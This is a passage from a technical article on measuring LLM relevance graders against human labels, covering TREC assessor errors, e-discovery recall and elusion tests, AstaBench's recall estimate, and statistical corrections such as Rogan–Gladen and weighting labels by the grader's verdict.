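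Some assessors read carelessly and missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others credited a passage with something it didn't contain, perhaps because they already knew it. In one example from *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a longer version of the study, an answer says Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives those ages, but the assessor chose "no support". GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists or ignoring the end of a sentence.

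Llama 3.1 405B also relabelled the disagreements. On the 22 topics, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, against 0.29 for the human reader. The two models probably make some of the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor tiebreaker between a grader and a person.

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose from 56% to 72%. Easier topics could explain part of the rise, but the assessors probably also deferred to GPT-4o in borderline cases, since most of the change involved the "partial" label. The share of pairs that GPT-4o marked "full" and the assessor marked "no support" barely changed, from 5.9% to 6.3%.

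Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) got a more one-sided result in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*. The track's 2020 and 2021 tests used two-minute segments of podcast transcripts, and one assessor judged each topic. Five language models regraded all 18,284 query-segment pairs. In 826 pairs, the assessor and most of the models chose opposite ends of the 0-to-3 scale.

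Three search researchers independently judged a random 22 of the 826 pairs. They agreed well with one another and with the models, but not with the original assessors. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.67 to 0.82 between the researchers, 0.71 to 0.86 between each researcher and the models, and −0.55 to −0.77 between the researchers and the assessors. The way the pairs were selected exaggerates the disagreement with the assessors, because anyone who sided with the models on these pairs had to disagree sharply with the assessor.

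The assessors could listen to the audio and read the transcript on either side of a segment, while the researchers read only the segment and followed the models' instructions. Some labels may differ for that reason and not because an assessor was careless.

Comparing the two years points more clearly to a problem with the human labels. The share of pairs that the assessor graded 0 and every model graded 2 or higher rose from 2.5% in 2020 to 11.4% in 2021. The topics were different, but the models and the prompt were the same, so lenient grading alone can't easily explain the increase. Kendall's tau between the human and model rankings of the search systems also fell, from at least 0.81 in 2020 to between 0.60 and 0.72 in 2021. A low tau can therefore be a sign of either bad human labels or a bad grader.

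### Why people disagree about relevance

Lawyers measure agreement between two reviewers with overlap, which is the number of documents both mark relevant divided by the number at least one marks relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) lists overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 between professional reviewers. At those rates, two reviewers who each mark 100 documents relevant have only 27 to 52 in common.

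Even the same expert judged documents inconsistently at different times, with an overlap of 0.602 to 0.806, equivalent to 75 to 89 shared documents out of 100. Fatigue and shifting standards are likely reasons. None of these studies measured fatigue, but a tired reader could easily miss a statement at the end of a passage, as TREC's assessors did.

Agreement is also modest in search evaluations outside law. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), one expert and two trained raters graded engineering documents on a three-point scale, and all three chose the same grade for 63.8% of 290 items. The eight annotators in *REANIMATOR* (2025) had an average kappa of about 0.35 on a four-point scale. They agreed more on passages when they only had to choose between relevant and not relevant.

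Vague questions cause some of the disagreement. The 2019 query "do goldfish grow" could be about whether goldfish grow, how large they get or what conditions they need. The track's queries come from Bing's logs, and nobody recorded what the searchers wanted.

People also set different thresholds for how much of an answer is enough. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), new annotators often lowered the original grades, for instance from 2 to 1, which changes a passage from relevant to irrelevant on TREC's scale. They also agreed more with one another than with the first annotators. These results are evidence against assuming that a new reader will usually find relevance the first one missed. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) suggests that language models' thresholds are consistent but more lenient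 than people's.

In other cases, nobody judged the passage. It was outside the assessors' pool, so it counted as irrelevant by default. Before counting false positives, a team should check whether each negative label came from an assessor or from this default.

### Writing out what the searcher wants

TREC's older tests make each query less vague by adding a description of what the searcher has in mind and a narrative, which often states what makes a document relevant or irrelevant. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had language models write both texts for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning queries, which lack them. Four open models then graded the passages with and without these texts. The table shows the share of passages judged relevant.

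| Information given to the graders | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Query and description | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Query and narrative | 60.1% | 51.5% |
| All three | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| *Original human labels* | 44.3% | 31.7% |

The narrative accounts for nearly all of the drop. With all three texts, the four models also agreed more with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on the 2019 queries and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the 2020 queries. The models still accepted many more passages than people did, so vague queries explain only part of their leniency.

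These shares appear to include every grade above 0, whereas TREC's usual cut-off is 2. At that cut-off, a written description can make a grader too strict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave a 2 or 3 to 29% of the 2019 passages when it was given only the query, but to 11% when it also had a description and narrative written from the query alone. The assessors' average grade was 0.79 and 44.3% of their grades were above 0, so they must have given a 2 or 3 to between 17% and 35% of the passages.

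The results improved when the model that wrote the texts also saw one relevant and one irrelevant passage. The share of 2s and 3s was 18%, and kappa with the assessors was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the query alone. A model that writes a description is still guessing what the searcher wanted, and graders who share the guess will agree more often even if it is wrong. If a team can ask its users what they meant, their answers are a better source than the model's description.

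### What a 5% human error rate does to grader precision

Suppose a grader accepts the retrieved passages for 1,000 questions and is right about 800 of them, so its true precision is 80%. People then label all 1,000 and make random mistakes on 5%. They wrongly reject 40 of the 800 sufficient cases and wrongly accept 10 of the 200 insufficient ones. The human labels now support only 770 of the grader's verdicts, and its measured precision is 77%. In general:

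measured precision = 0.05 + 0.90 × true precision

Of the 230 apparent false positives, 40 are human mistakes, or about 17%. That share rises quickly as the grader improves:

| True precision | Measured precision | Apparent false positives that are human mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 77% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 32% |
| 98% | 93% | 72% |

This helps reconcile the evidence. Most of a weak grader's apparent false positives are grading errors, while most of a very good grader's could be labelling errors, even if the people labelled equally well in both cases.

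Re-reading only the disputed cases partly solves the problem. A perfect reader who checks the 230 apparent false positives will find the 40 human mistakes, which raises the measured precision to 81%. That is slightly too high, because nobody checks the 10 bad cases that both the grader and the labellers accepted. If the reader can also see the grader's verdicts and defers to them on 40 of the 190 real false positives, the figure rises to 85%.

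The example assumes that human mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. If both wrongly accept passages that repeat the question, the labellers will accept more than 10 of the 200 insufficient cases. Measured precision could then be too high even before anyone re-reads a case.

### How to make the labels

A team that wants to measure its grader's error can avoid most of these problems with a few rules:

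- **Draw cases at random** from everything the grader judged, including its rejections and the cases that nobody disputes. The next section covers how many to draw.
- **Write the definition first.** It should settle whether a partial answer counts, whether a passage must name its subject and what to do with an ambiguous question. Borderline examples help more than general wording. At TREC in 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues had assessors count the listed parts of a request that a passage covered, which left less room for personal thresholds.
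- **Show labellers what the answering model will see.** If the model gets a 100-word passage, a labeller who reads the whole web page may accept text that the model can't interpret.
- **Hide the grader's verdict**, its explanation and the name of the retriever, and mix accepted and rejected cases together.
- **Have a second person label a random subset** without seeing the first person's labels. The team should report their agreement before they discuss any differences, along with each person's share of "yes" labels.
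- **Decide in advance how to settle splits**, for example by asking a third person who sees neither label. The grader and other language models shouldn't have a vote.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, shows that such rules can work on a larger scale. Its 32 annotators each had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before they started. When two of them disagreed, a log kept both original labels. Agreement on the survey's main set of categories was 89.8%, with a kappa of 0.87, before the annotators settled their differences.

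Disputed cases are still worth reading once the blind labels are complete, because they show which mistakes the grader makes and where the definition is unclear. If the team then changes the definition, people need to relabel the whole sample. Correcting only the disputed labels would bring back the bias in the grader's favour.

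## Legal and scientific search, where the number of relevant documents is unknown

Lawyers preparing a case and scientists reviewing a field need nearly every relevant document, so they care about document recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search returned. An evaluator usually has to estimate the total, so mistakes in judging relevance affect both the count of relevant documents returned and the estimated total. A lenient grader can therefore make document recall look too high or too low.

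### Forty searches for a lawsuit

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that finds documents containing chosen words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals turned each request into queries, sent the results to the lawyer and revised the queries until the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

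Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the searches and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches found only 20% of the relevant documents. The lawyers saw only the retrieved documents, most of which were relevant, so they had no sign that so many others were missing.

The missing documents were hard to count. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), a later account of the study, reports that most searches had 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25 to 0.5% of the collection. As a control, the researchers took a random sample of the whole collection, and it contained no missed relevant documents. This is unsurprising, because if missed relevant documents make up 0.3% of a collection, a random sample of 400 has a 30% chance of containing none.

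They therefore sampled where missed documents were most likely to be. If the lawyer's final query required the terms A, B, C and D, they looked at documents with A, B and C but not D, then at those with A, B and D but not C, and so on. Excluding one, two or three of the four terms gives 14 sets that don't overlap. They also added synonyms to the queries. The lawyers judged random samples from these sets without knowing they were samples, and the researchers scaled up the results to estimate how many relevant documents each search had missed.

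The 20% is an upper estimate because it doesn't account for relevant documents outside these sets. Blair warns that evaluators who search half-heartedly for missed documents will report high recall.

Errors by the lawyers could have pushed the estimate the other way, because each sampled document they wrongly judged relevant raised the estimated number of relevant documents the search had missed. To check their consistency, the researchers sent them some retrieved sets again, up to months later. According to Blair, the lawyers never changed a document from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. The experts in the previous section were far less consistent and often disagreed with their own earlier judgments. But the sets the lawyers rechecked were mostly relevant, so this check is weaker evidence of how they judged the samples, where relevant documents were scarcer.

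### The elusion test

Lawyers now use a simpler version of this sampling. In US litigation, each side has to search its own files for responsive documents, meaning those the other side has requested. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the null set, which is all the documents the search discarded. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is responsive.

The elusion test is most common when software trained on reviewers' decisions predicts which documents are responsive. But in the *City of Rockford* case, a US court required one for an ordinary keyword search, as e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes.

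ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example with 150,000 documents. Lawyers read 50,000 that the software had put first and found 30,000 responsive. They then sampled 383 of the 100,000 they hadn't read, and five were responsive. The calculation goes as follows:

missed documents = 5/383 × 100,000 ≈ 1,305

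estimated recall = 30,000 ÷ (30,000 + 1,305) ≈ 96%

The 95% Wilson interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.6% to 3.0%, which puts recall between 91% and 98%.

A party that reports only the elusion rate can make a poor search look thorough, because recall also depends on how many responsive documents the search found. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 and the sample had still given an elusion rate of 1.3%, estimated recall would be 43%, with an interval from 25% to 64%.

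The result also depends on which documents count as the null set. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that evaluators often sample only the documents nobody has read, which leaves out those that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. If 1,000 of the 20,000 documents the lawyers rejected in the example were responsive, recall would be 93% instead of 96%, and a sample of unread documents could not reveal the difference. According to the law firm Sidley, a special master (a court-appointed expert) in a patent case about neck-worn fans used a broader definition that includes the rejected documents.

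### Assessor errors where relevant documents are rare

The ACEDS example assumes that the people reading the sample make no mistakes. Each of the 383 sampled documents represents 261 in the null set, so one wrong verdict changes the estimated number of missed documents by 261. In the version with 1,000 documents found, if two of the five "responsive" verdicts were wrong, estimated recall should have been 56% instead of 43%.

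False positives cause most of the error because irrelevant documents are so much more common. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 discarded documents are relevant, and an LLM grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate grades them all. It accepts 90 of the relevant documents and 999 of the others, giving an estimate of 1,089 missed documents instead of 100. If the search had found 1,000 relevant documents, estimated recall would be 48%, but true recall would be 91%. Few human assessors or LLM graders in the earlier sections had a false-positive rate as low as 1%, although most of those tests used documents that were harder to judge than most of a null set.

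Evaluators often divide a collection into strata, such as documents that several systems found and documents that none found, and sample each at a different rate. The stratum of documents that no system found is usually the largest and has the fewest relevant documents, so one wrong judgment there can change the estimated number of relevant documents by hundreds.

TREC's Legal Track let competing teams appeal against assessors' decisions, and an authority on the topic settled the appeals. In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) suggested that the authority should instead check a random sample of the assessments, from which evaluators could estimate the error rates. Appeals correct only the decisions that somebody contests, and a team has little reason to contest a verdict on a document it didn't retrieve. A random check covers those verdicts too. If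 the authority overturns half of the sampled "relevant" verdicts in a stratum and none of the others, the evaluator can halve the estimated number of relevant documents in that stratum.

### Estimated recall in AstaBench

Some recent tests of scientific search set the denominator of recall with a rule of thumb instead of sampling. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for AI research assistants. In one of them, PaperFindingBench, a system must find scientific papers. The designers know the complete answer to 91 of its 333 queries, such as a request for one known paper or for papers from a given conference. The other 242 describe a subject, such as clustering-based attention mechanisms in Transformer models, and nobody knows how many papers qualify.

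For these queries, the designers ran several versions of Ai2's own search system, PaperFinder, with a very lenient threshold and combined the results. They multiplied the size of the combined set by a factor between 2 and 10, using larger factors for smaller sets, to leave room for papers that PaperFinder had missed. The result is the estimated set size, E. A system's score is then:

estimated recall = (papers judged relevant among the first E results) ÷ E

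The cut-off at E keeps the score from exceeding 1 and discourages systems from padding their lists. The benchmark then takes the harmonic mean of this score and nDCG, the measure of ranking quality described earlier.

A language model judges each paper's relevance against a list of weighted criteria. It receives only short passages of evidence, which the search system has to supply, and not the full paper. According to Rasyn, the developer of a competing system called IRIS, the official software uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

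Another language model wrote the criteria. People checked them for a fifth of the queries and made mostly minor changes. Bragg and colleagues say the criteria worked very well on queries for which people had already labelled some papers, but give no error rate for the judge's verdicts. Checking the criteria doesn't measure the judge's false positives, because a judge can misapply a well-written criterion.

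In this design, a false positive can only raise the score, because the judge's verdicts don't change E. The factor matters even more. Suppose 100 relevant papers exist, a system returns 60 of them plus 40 irrelevant ones, and the judge accepts 64 papers: all 60 relevant ones and four irrelevant ones. If the lenient runs found 50 papers, doubling that count gives an E of 100 and a score of 64%, while multiplying it by four gives an E of 200 and a score of 32%. True recall is 60% in both cases. Every system is scored against the same E on a given query, so the score is more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how much of the literature one of them finds.

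Even comparisons need some caution. On the 66 public validation queries, IRIS scored 0.382 overall and Ai2's system 0.380, which Rasyn calls a tie. IRIS's score on the subject queries ranged from 0.228 to 0.249 across runs. Rasyn attributes this to inconsistent verdicts from the judge, though some settings also changed between runs.

IRIS also chooses its papers by having a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the top 400 candidates with the benchmark's own grading prompt. Rasyn says it did this so that selection would match grading. This makes the evaluation circular, as at TREC.

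A rough count of the relevant documents may be enough when the aim is a good answer, but not for a lawyer, who needs the documents themselves. Schwartz and colleagues calculated a score combining precision and recall, using the number of relevant documents in the first 2k results in place of the unknown total. When k was large compared with the true number of relevant documents, on some datasets this score tracked the quality of a language model's answers slightly better than the score based on the true total.

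### Which way errors move the estimate

When the grader's labels also determine the denominator of recall, the direction of the bias depends on whether its mistakes are among the retrieved or the unretrieved documents. The same search found 60 of 100 relevant documents, along with 40 irrelevant ones. Suppose the rest of the collection contains the 40 missed documents and 10,000 irrelevant ones, and the grader accepts every relevant document, 10% of the retrieved irrelevant documents and 1% of the unretrieved irrelevant ones. That adds 4 false positives to the retrieved set and 100 to the rest, because the lower error rate applies to 250 times as many documents. Estimated recall is then 64/204, or 31%, although true recall is 60%.

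The estimate can also be too high when the evaluator judges only a pool of several systems' results, as TREC does. Suppose the pool contains the retrieved documents, 20 of the 40 relevant documents the search missed, and 100 other documents that are irrelevant. With the same error rates, the grader accepts 64 retrieved documents and 21 others, so the estimated recall is 64/85, or 75%. A perfect grader would also give 75%, because the pool leaves out 20 relevant documents.

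Suppose instead that the search system used the grader to choose its results, and returned every document the grader would accept except the 40 relevant documents, which the system never gave it during the search. The 40 irrelevant documents in the results are then the grader's only false positives, and the estimated recall is 100/140, or 71%.

| Case (true recall 60%) | Retrieved, counted as relevant | Not retrieved, counted as relevant | Estimated recall |
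|---|---|---|---|
| Grader reads the whole collection | 64 | 140 | 31% |
| Pool misses 20 relevant documents | 64 | 21 | 75% |
| Errors only among retrieved documents | 100 | 40 | 71% |

One condition covers all three. Let r be the number of relevant documents retrieved and R the number that exist. Let a be the amount by which errors change the count of retrieved relevant documents, and b the amount by which they change the total. The estimate is (r + a) ÷ (R + b), and it is too high when:

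a > b × (r ÷ R)

If the grader's only errors are false positives, it overstates recall when the share of those errors that fall in the retrieved set is greater than true recall. In the first case, 4 of the 104 false positives are in the retrieved set, or about 4%, far below the true recall of 60%. The grader could make at most two mistakes on the 10,000 unretrieved documents without pushing the estimate below 60%. In the pool case, b is negative because the pool leaves out more relevant documents than the grader adds false positives.

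Grading errors can also cancel out. If a search finds 60 of 100 relevant documents, a grader that misses 10% of the relevant documents in both the retrieved and unretrieved sets, and makes no other mistakes, counts 54 out of 90, so the estimated recall is still 60%.

In *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) measured how many relevant passages a pool can miss. Their queries ask for members of a group, such as artists who designed camouflage in the First World War, and a passage is relevant if it shows that someone belongs to the group. For 23 queries, they pooled the top 20 passages from 12 search systems and found 346 relevant ones. They found 990 by following links from Wikipedia's lists of group members and grading the passages with GPT-4. The pool contained 35 more that this method missed, which brought the total to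 1,025. The pool therefore held about a third of the known relevant passages. If one of the 12 systems had found half of the pool's relevant passages in its top 20, its recall would be 50% measured against the pool and 17% measured against the larger total.

The larger count also contains errors. In a separate sample, human raters disagreed with GPT-4 on 141 of 650 passages it had labelled relevant and 57 of 650 it had labelled irrelevant. The raters could see GPT-4's labels, so they may have accepted some wrong ones. If those rates apply to the 3,206 passages GPT-4 labelled for the 23 queries, about 215 of the 990 it labelled relevant were irrelevant, and about 194 of those it labelled irrelevant were relevant. Correcting both kinds of error would hardly change the total, but recall could still be wrong for a system that retrieved many more passages with one kind of error than the other.

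False positives take fairly little work to remove when relevant documents are rare, because they are all among the documents the grader accepted. In the 31% example, people could read the 204 accepted documents and arrive at the true 60% without opening the other 9,936. Wrongly rejected documents are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of correct rejections. A random sample may contain none, so an evaluator has to look first where the missed documents are most likely to be, as Blair and Maron did.

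## Job matching at Indeed: correcting a rate with a small human-labelled sample

The job-search company Indeed matches people to jobs using structured information such as skills, credentials and types of work experience. Some of its recommendations are poor because of problems with work experience. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) describes how a team used a language model to estimate what share of these recommendations Indeed could fix with information its system could already represent. A high share would favour making better use of that information, while a low share would mean the system first needed new ways to represent what was missing.

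The model classified about 4,000 records and marked 56.4% as fixable. People then reviewed about 100 records. Against their labels, the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. Correcting for the model's errors raised the estimated share of fixable records to 66.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. Indeed used the estimate in deciding to proceed, but did not treat it as a precise threshold.

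The correction raised the estimate because the model missed more fixable records than it wrongly accepted. By the threshold formula given earlier, a model with these error rates overstates a true share below 46% and understates one above it. But the interval includes the raw 56.4%, so 100 labels were too few to establish that the raw figure was too low.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Indeed's formula comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the earlier equation for the observed rate p and solves it for the true rate θ, where q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity:

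θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The numerator is the observed rate minus the false-positive rate, and the denominator is Youden's J. For Indeed, the calculation is:

(0.564 + 0.778 − 1) ÷ (0.778 + 0.735 − 1) = 0.342 ÷ 0.513 ≈ 67%

Dividing by J also magnifies errors. At a J of 0.513, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about two points in the corrected rate. Simulations at Indeed covered three classifiers, with J at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, using a true rate of 30% and between 100 and 1,000 human labels. The estimates for the best classifier stayed fairly close to 30% even with few labels, while those for the worst were widely scattered. With 100 labels, the variance formula below gives the three classifiers margins of about ±8, ±18 and more than ±100 points, the last of which is useless because the true rate has to be between 0 and 100%.

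Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore recommends checking and reporting J before trusting a corrected rate. He cites a 2003 epidemiology result that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. This can happen when the raw rate has little bias and the correction adds a lot of random error.

### The interval and how to divide the labels

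Lee and colleagues, whose error rates appeared in the first worked example, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Its width comes from this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ J²

Here n is the number of cases the grader judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled cases that are truly negative and truly positive. The three terms are the uncertainty in the observed rate, in the specificity and in the sensitivity. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. They also shift the interval's centre slightly.

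Running the grader on more cases reduces only the first term. If Indeed had known the sensitivity and specificity exactly, its 4,000 records would have given a margin of about ±3 points. The published margin is ±19 points, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 graded cases, 200 labels, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The interval contained the true rate in close to 95% of runs, whatever the true rate was. An interval calculated from the raw rate almost never contained it, except near the few true rates where the grader's errors cancelled out.

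They also advise dividing the labels unevenly between true negatives and true positives. When the grader is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly:

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]

More labels go to the class where the grader errs more often, and the share going to true negatives rises as the grader says yes less often. Since the error rates aren't known, the team first labels a pilot of, say, ten cases from each class, uses it to estimate the best ratio of negatives to positives, then assigns the remaining labels. With an observed rate of 30% and the error rates from the simulation, that ratio is 2.33 × 1.73, or about 4 to 1, so about four in five labels should go to true negatives.

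The paper uses the same figures to show how many labels a narrow interval needs, and concludes that about 200, split equally, give one narrower than 0.1 (10 percentage points). This is an unusually easy case because the corrected rate, (0.3 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, is zero, so the formula cuts off the negative half of the interval. The 200 also seems to be the count for each class rather than the total, because by the paper's formula, 100 labels of each class give an interval from 0 to 0.13, and 200 of each give 0 to 0.096.

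Rates in the middle of the range need more labels. If the same grader reported 60%, the corrected rate would be 50%, and an interval of that width would take about 640 labels, half from each class. Labelling a random sample and ignoring the grader would take about 380 labels.

### When the labels do better alone

Indeed's case has the same problem. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the model's errors, not to estimate directly how common fixable records are. If the 100 records were a random sample, the share that people marked as fixable would itself be an estimate of the true share, with a margin of about ±9 points, half that of the corrected rate.

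Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula beats labels alone, assuming that the grader can judge an unlimited number of cases. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, for a J of 0.71, and that minimum is enough only when the true rate is 50%. Indeed's model doesn't meet this condition, and neither does GPT-6 Luna on the closely matched passages described earlier, where its J was about 0.57. Gemini's J of 0.86 on Google's hard cases would meet it over a wide range of true rates. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another test set, AlpacaEval.

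In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. They compared how many human labels it took to correct each judge with how many it took to measure accuracy directly. Correction needed fewer labels for only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro, a text test, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The comparison favoured the judges because it assumed unlimited verdicts and the best division of labels.

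A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it saved human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its errors would take four times as many labels as direct measurement. GPT-5.5 was right in 89% of its verdicts on a small Llama model's answers and would save about 30% of the labels. A judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are correct, even if it can't pick out the wrong ones.

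Dividing labels by true class is also difficult in practice because, as Choi and colleagues point out, nobody knows a case's true class until a person has labelled it. If a retriever's true hit rate is 75%, a team has to label about 640 questions to find 160 true misses, and those labels would measure the hit rate directly.

The grader's verdict, however, is known before anyone labels the case. A team can measure the share of truly positive cases among the "yes" verdicts and among the "no" verdicts, then weight the two shares by how often the grader gave each verdict. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, no standard estimator using the same data is more precise than this one. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was the least precise of the corrections they compared. For Indeed, weighting by verdict would have given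 a margin of about ±8 points, again assuming a random sample.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 41 to 49 human labels at a time. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with methods equivalent to weighting by verdict, and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The usual formula, using the human labels alone, gives narrower intervals of 24 to 26 points. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts seem to have added nothing useful in samples this small.

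One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that sensitivity and specificity can carry over to data with a different true rate. The next section covers whether this holds when a team reuses a labelled sample for several systems.

### A retrieval check from start to finish

All the figures in this example are invented. A team runs 1,000 questions through its retriever, and an LLM grader labels 850 of them hits and 150 misses. The reported hit rate is 85%.

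The team draws 100 questions at random from the 850 and 50 at random from the 150. People label them without seeing the grader's verdicts, following the rules set out earlier. They confirm 88 of the 100 hits, and find that 2 of the 50 misses are really hits. The estimated hit rate is:

0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.748 + 0.006 = 75.4%

The grader therefore overstated recall by about ten points. Three things make the estimate uncertain, and each adds a term to the variance:

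| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Which accepted questions people labelled | 0.85² × 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 100 | 0.000763 |
| Which rejected questions people labelled | 0.15² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 50 | 0.000017 |
| Which 1,000 questions the team ran | 0.85 × 0.15 × (0.88 − 0.04)² ÷ 1,000 | 0.000090 |
| Total | | 0.000870 |

The square root of the total is 0.0295, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±6 points. The true hit rate is probably between 70% and 81%, so the reported 85% is too high to explain by chance.

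If the team had labelled 150 questions at random and ignored the grader, the variance would have been 0.754 × 0.246 ÷ 150, for a margin of about ±7 points. The grader's verdicts narrow the interval by only a point.

The third term accounts for the 1,000 questions being a sample of what users ask. A team that only wants the hit rate for those 1,000 can leave it out. It can also multiply each of the other terms by the unlabelled share of the group, as Choi and colleagues do in their formula for stratified samples. The margin then falls to about ±5 points.

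The labelled questions must be separate from those the team used to improve the grader's prompt, because a prompt adjusted to fit particular questions will look more accurate on them than on new ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the same advice and recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared. That minimum won't give a precise figure. At a hit rate of 75%, an estimate from 30 human labels alone has a margin of error of about ±15 points.

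### Sensitivity and specificity from a weighted sample

A common mistake is to calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from the 150 labelled questions and put them into the Rogan–Gladen formula. The left half of this table has the counts in the sample, and the right half scales them up to all 1,000 questions.

| | Sample: real hits | Sample: real misses | All questions: real hits | All questions: real misses |
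|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: hit | 88 | 12 | 748 | 102 |
| Grader: miss | 2 | 48 | 6 | 144 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 754 | 246 |

In the sample, sensitivity is 88/90, or 97.8%, and specificity is 48/60, or 80%. The formula then gives:

(0.85 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.978 + 0.80 − 1) = 83.6%

This estimate is eight points too high, so most of the correction is lost. The team labelled a third of the rejected questions but less than an eighth of the accepted ones, so correct rejections are over-represented in the sample and the grader appears much better at detecting misses than it is.

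The remedy is to weight each label by the number of questions it represents, which is 8.5 for an accepted question and 3 for a rejected one. Sensitivity becomes 748/754, or 99.2%, and specificity becomes 144/246, or 58.5%. The formula now gives:

(0.85 + 0.585 − 1) ÷ (0.992 + 0.585 − 1) = 75.4%

With these weights, the Rogan–Gladen formula always gives the same answer as weighting by verdict. The simple share of real hits in the sample, 90 out of 150, would put the hit rate at 60%, which is wrong in the other direction.

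Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes an invented screening programme in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Calculated from the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. When the results are weighted to represent all 500 people, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%. The error is in the opposite direction from the one in the retrieval check because the doctors mostly examined positives, while the team examined a larger share of the negatives.

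Weighting removes the bias, but the corrected sensitivity can depend on very few cases. If biopsies of people with normal scans had found one case of disease instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few false negatives.

The hit rate in the retrieval check is much steadier. Each real hit found among the 50 labelled misses represents three questions in 1,000, so finding one more or one fewer moves the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. A team can therefore report the corrected hit rate with some confidence even when it has too few false negatives to estimate the grader's sensitivity well.

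### Labelling questions, not passages

The hit rate is a share of questions, so the labellers need to decide whether each question is a hit. If the grader judged ten passages separately, the labeller gives one answer for all ten. The labeller can confirm a hit by finding one passage, or a combination of passages, that is enough to answer the question, but has to read all ten to confirm a miss.

Labels on single passages can produce the wrong correction even when each label is right. Suppose the grader accepted three sufficient passages for each of the 748 real hits in the example, and one insufficient passage for each of the 102 false hits. Then 2,244 of the 2,346 accepted passages are sufficient, a precision of 96%. Multiplying the reported 85% by this figure would give 81% instead of the correct 75%. Easy questions have more sufficient passages, so they count several times in the passage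 precision but only once in the hit rate.

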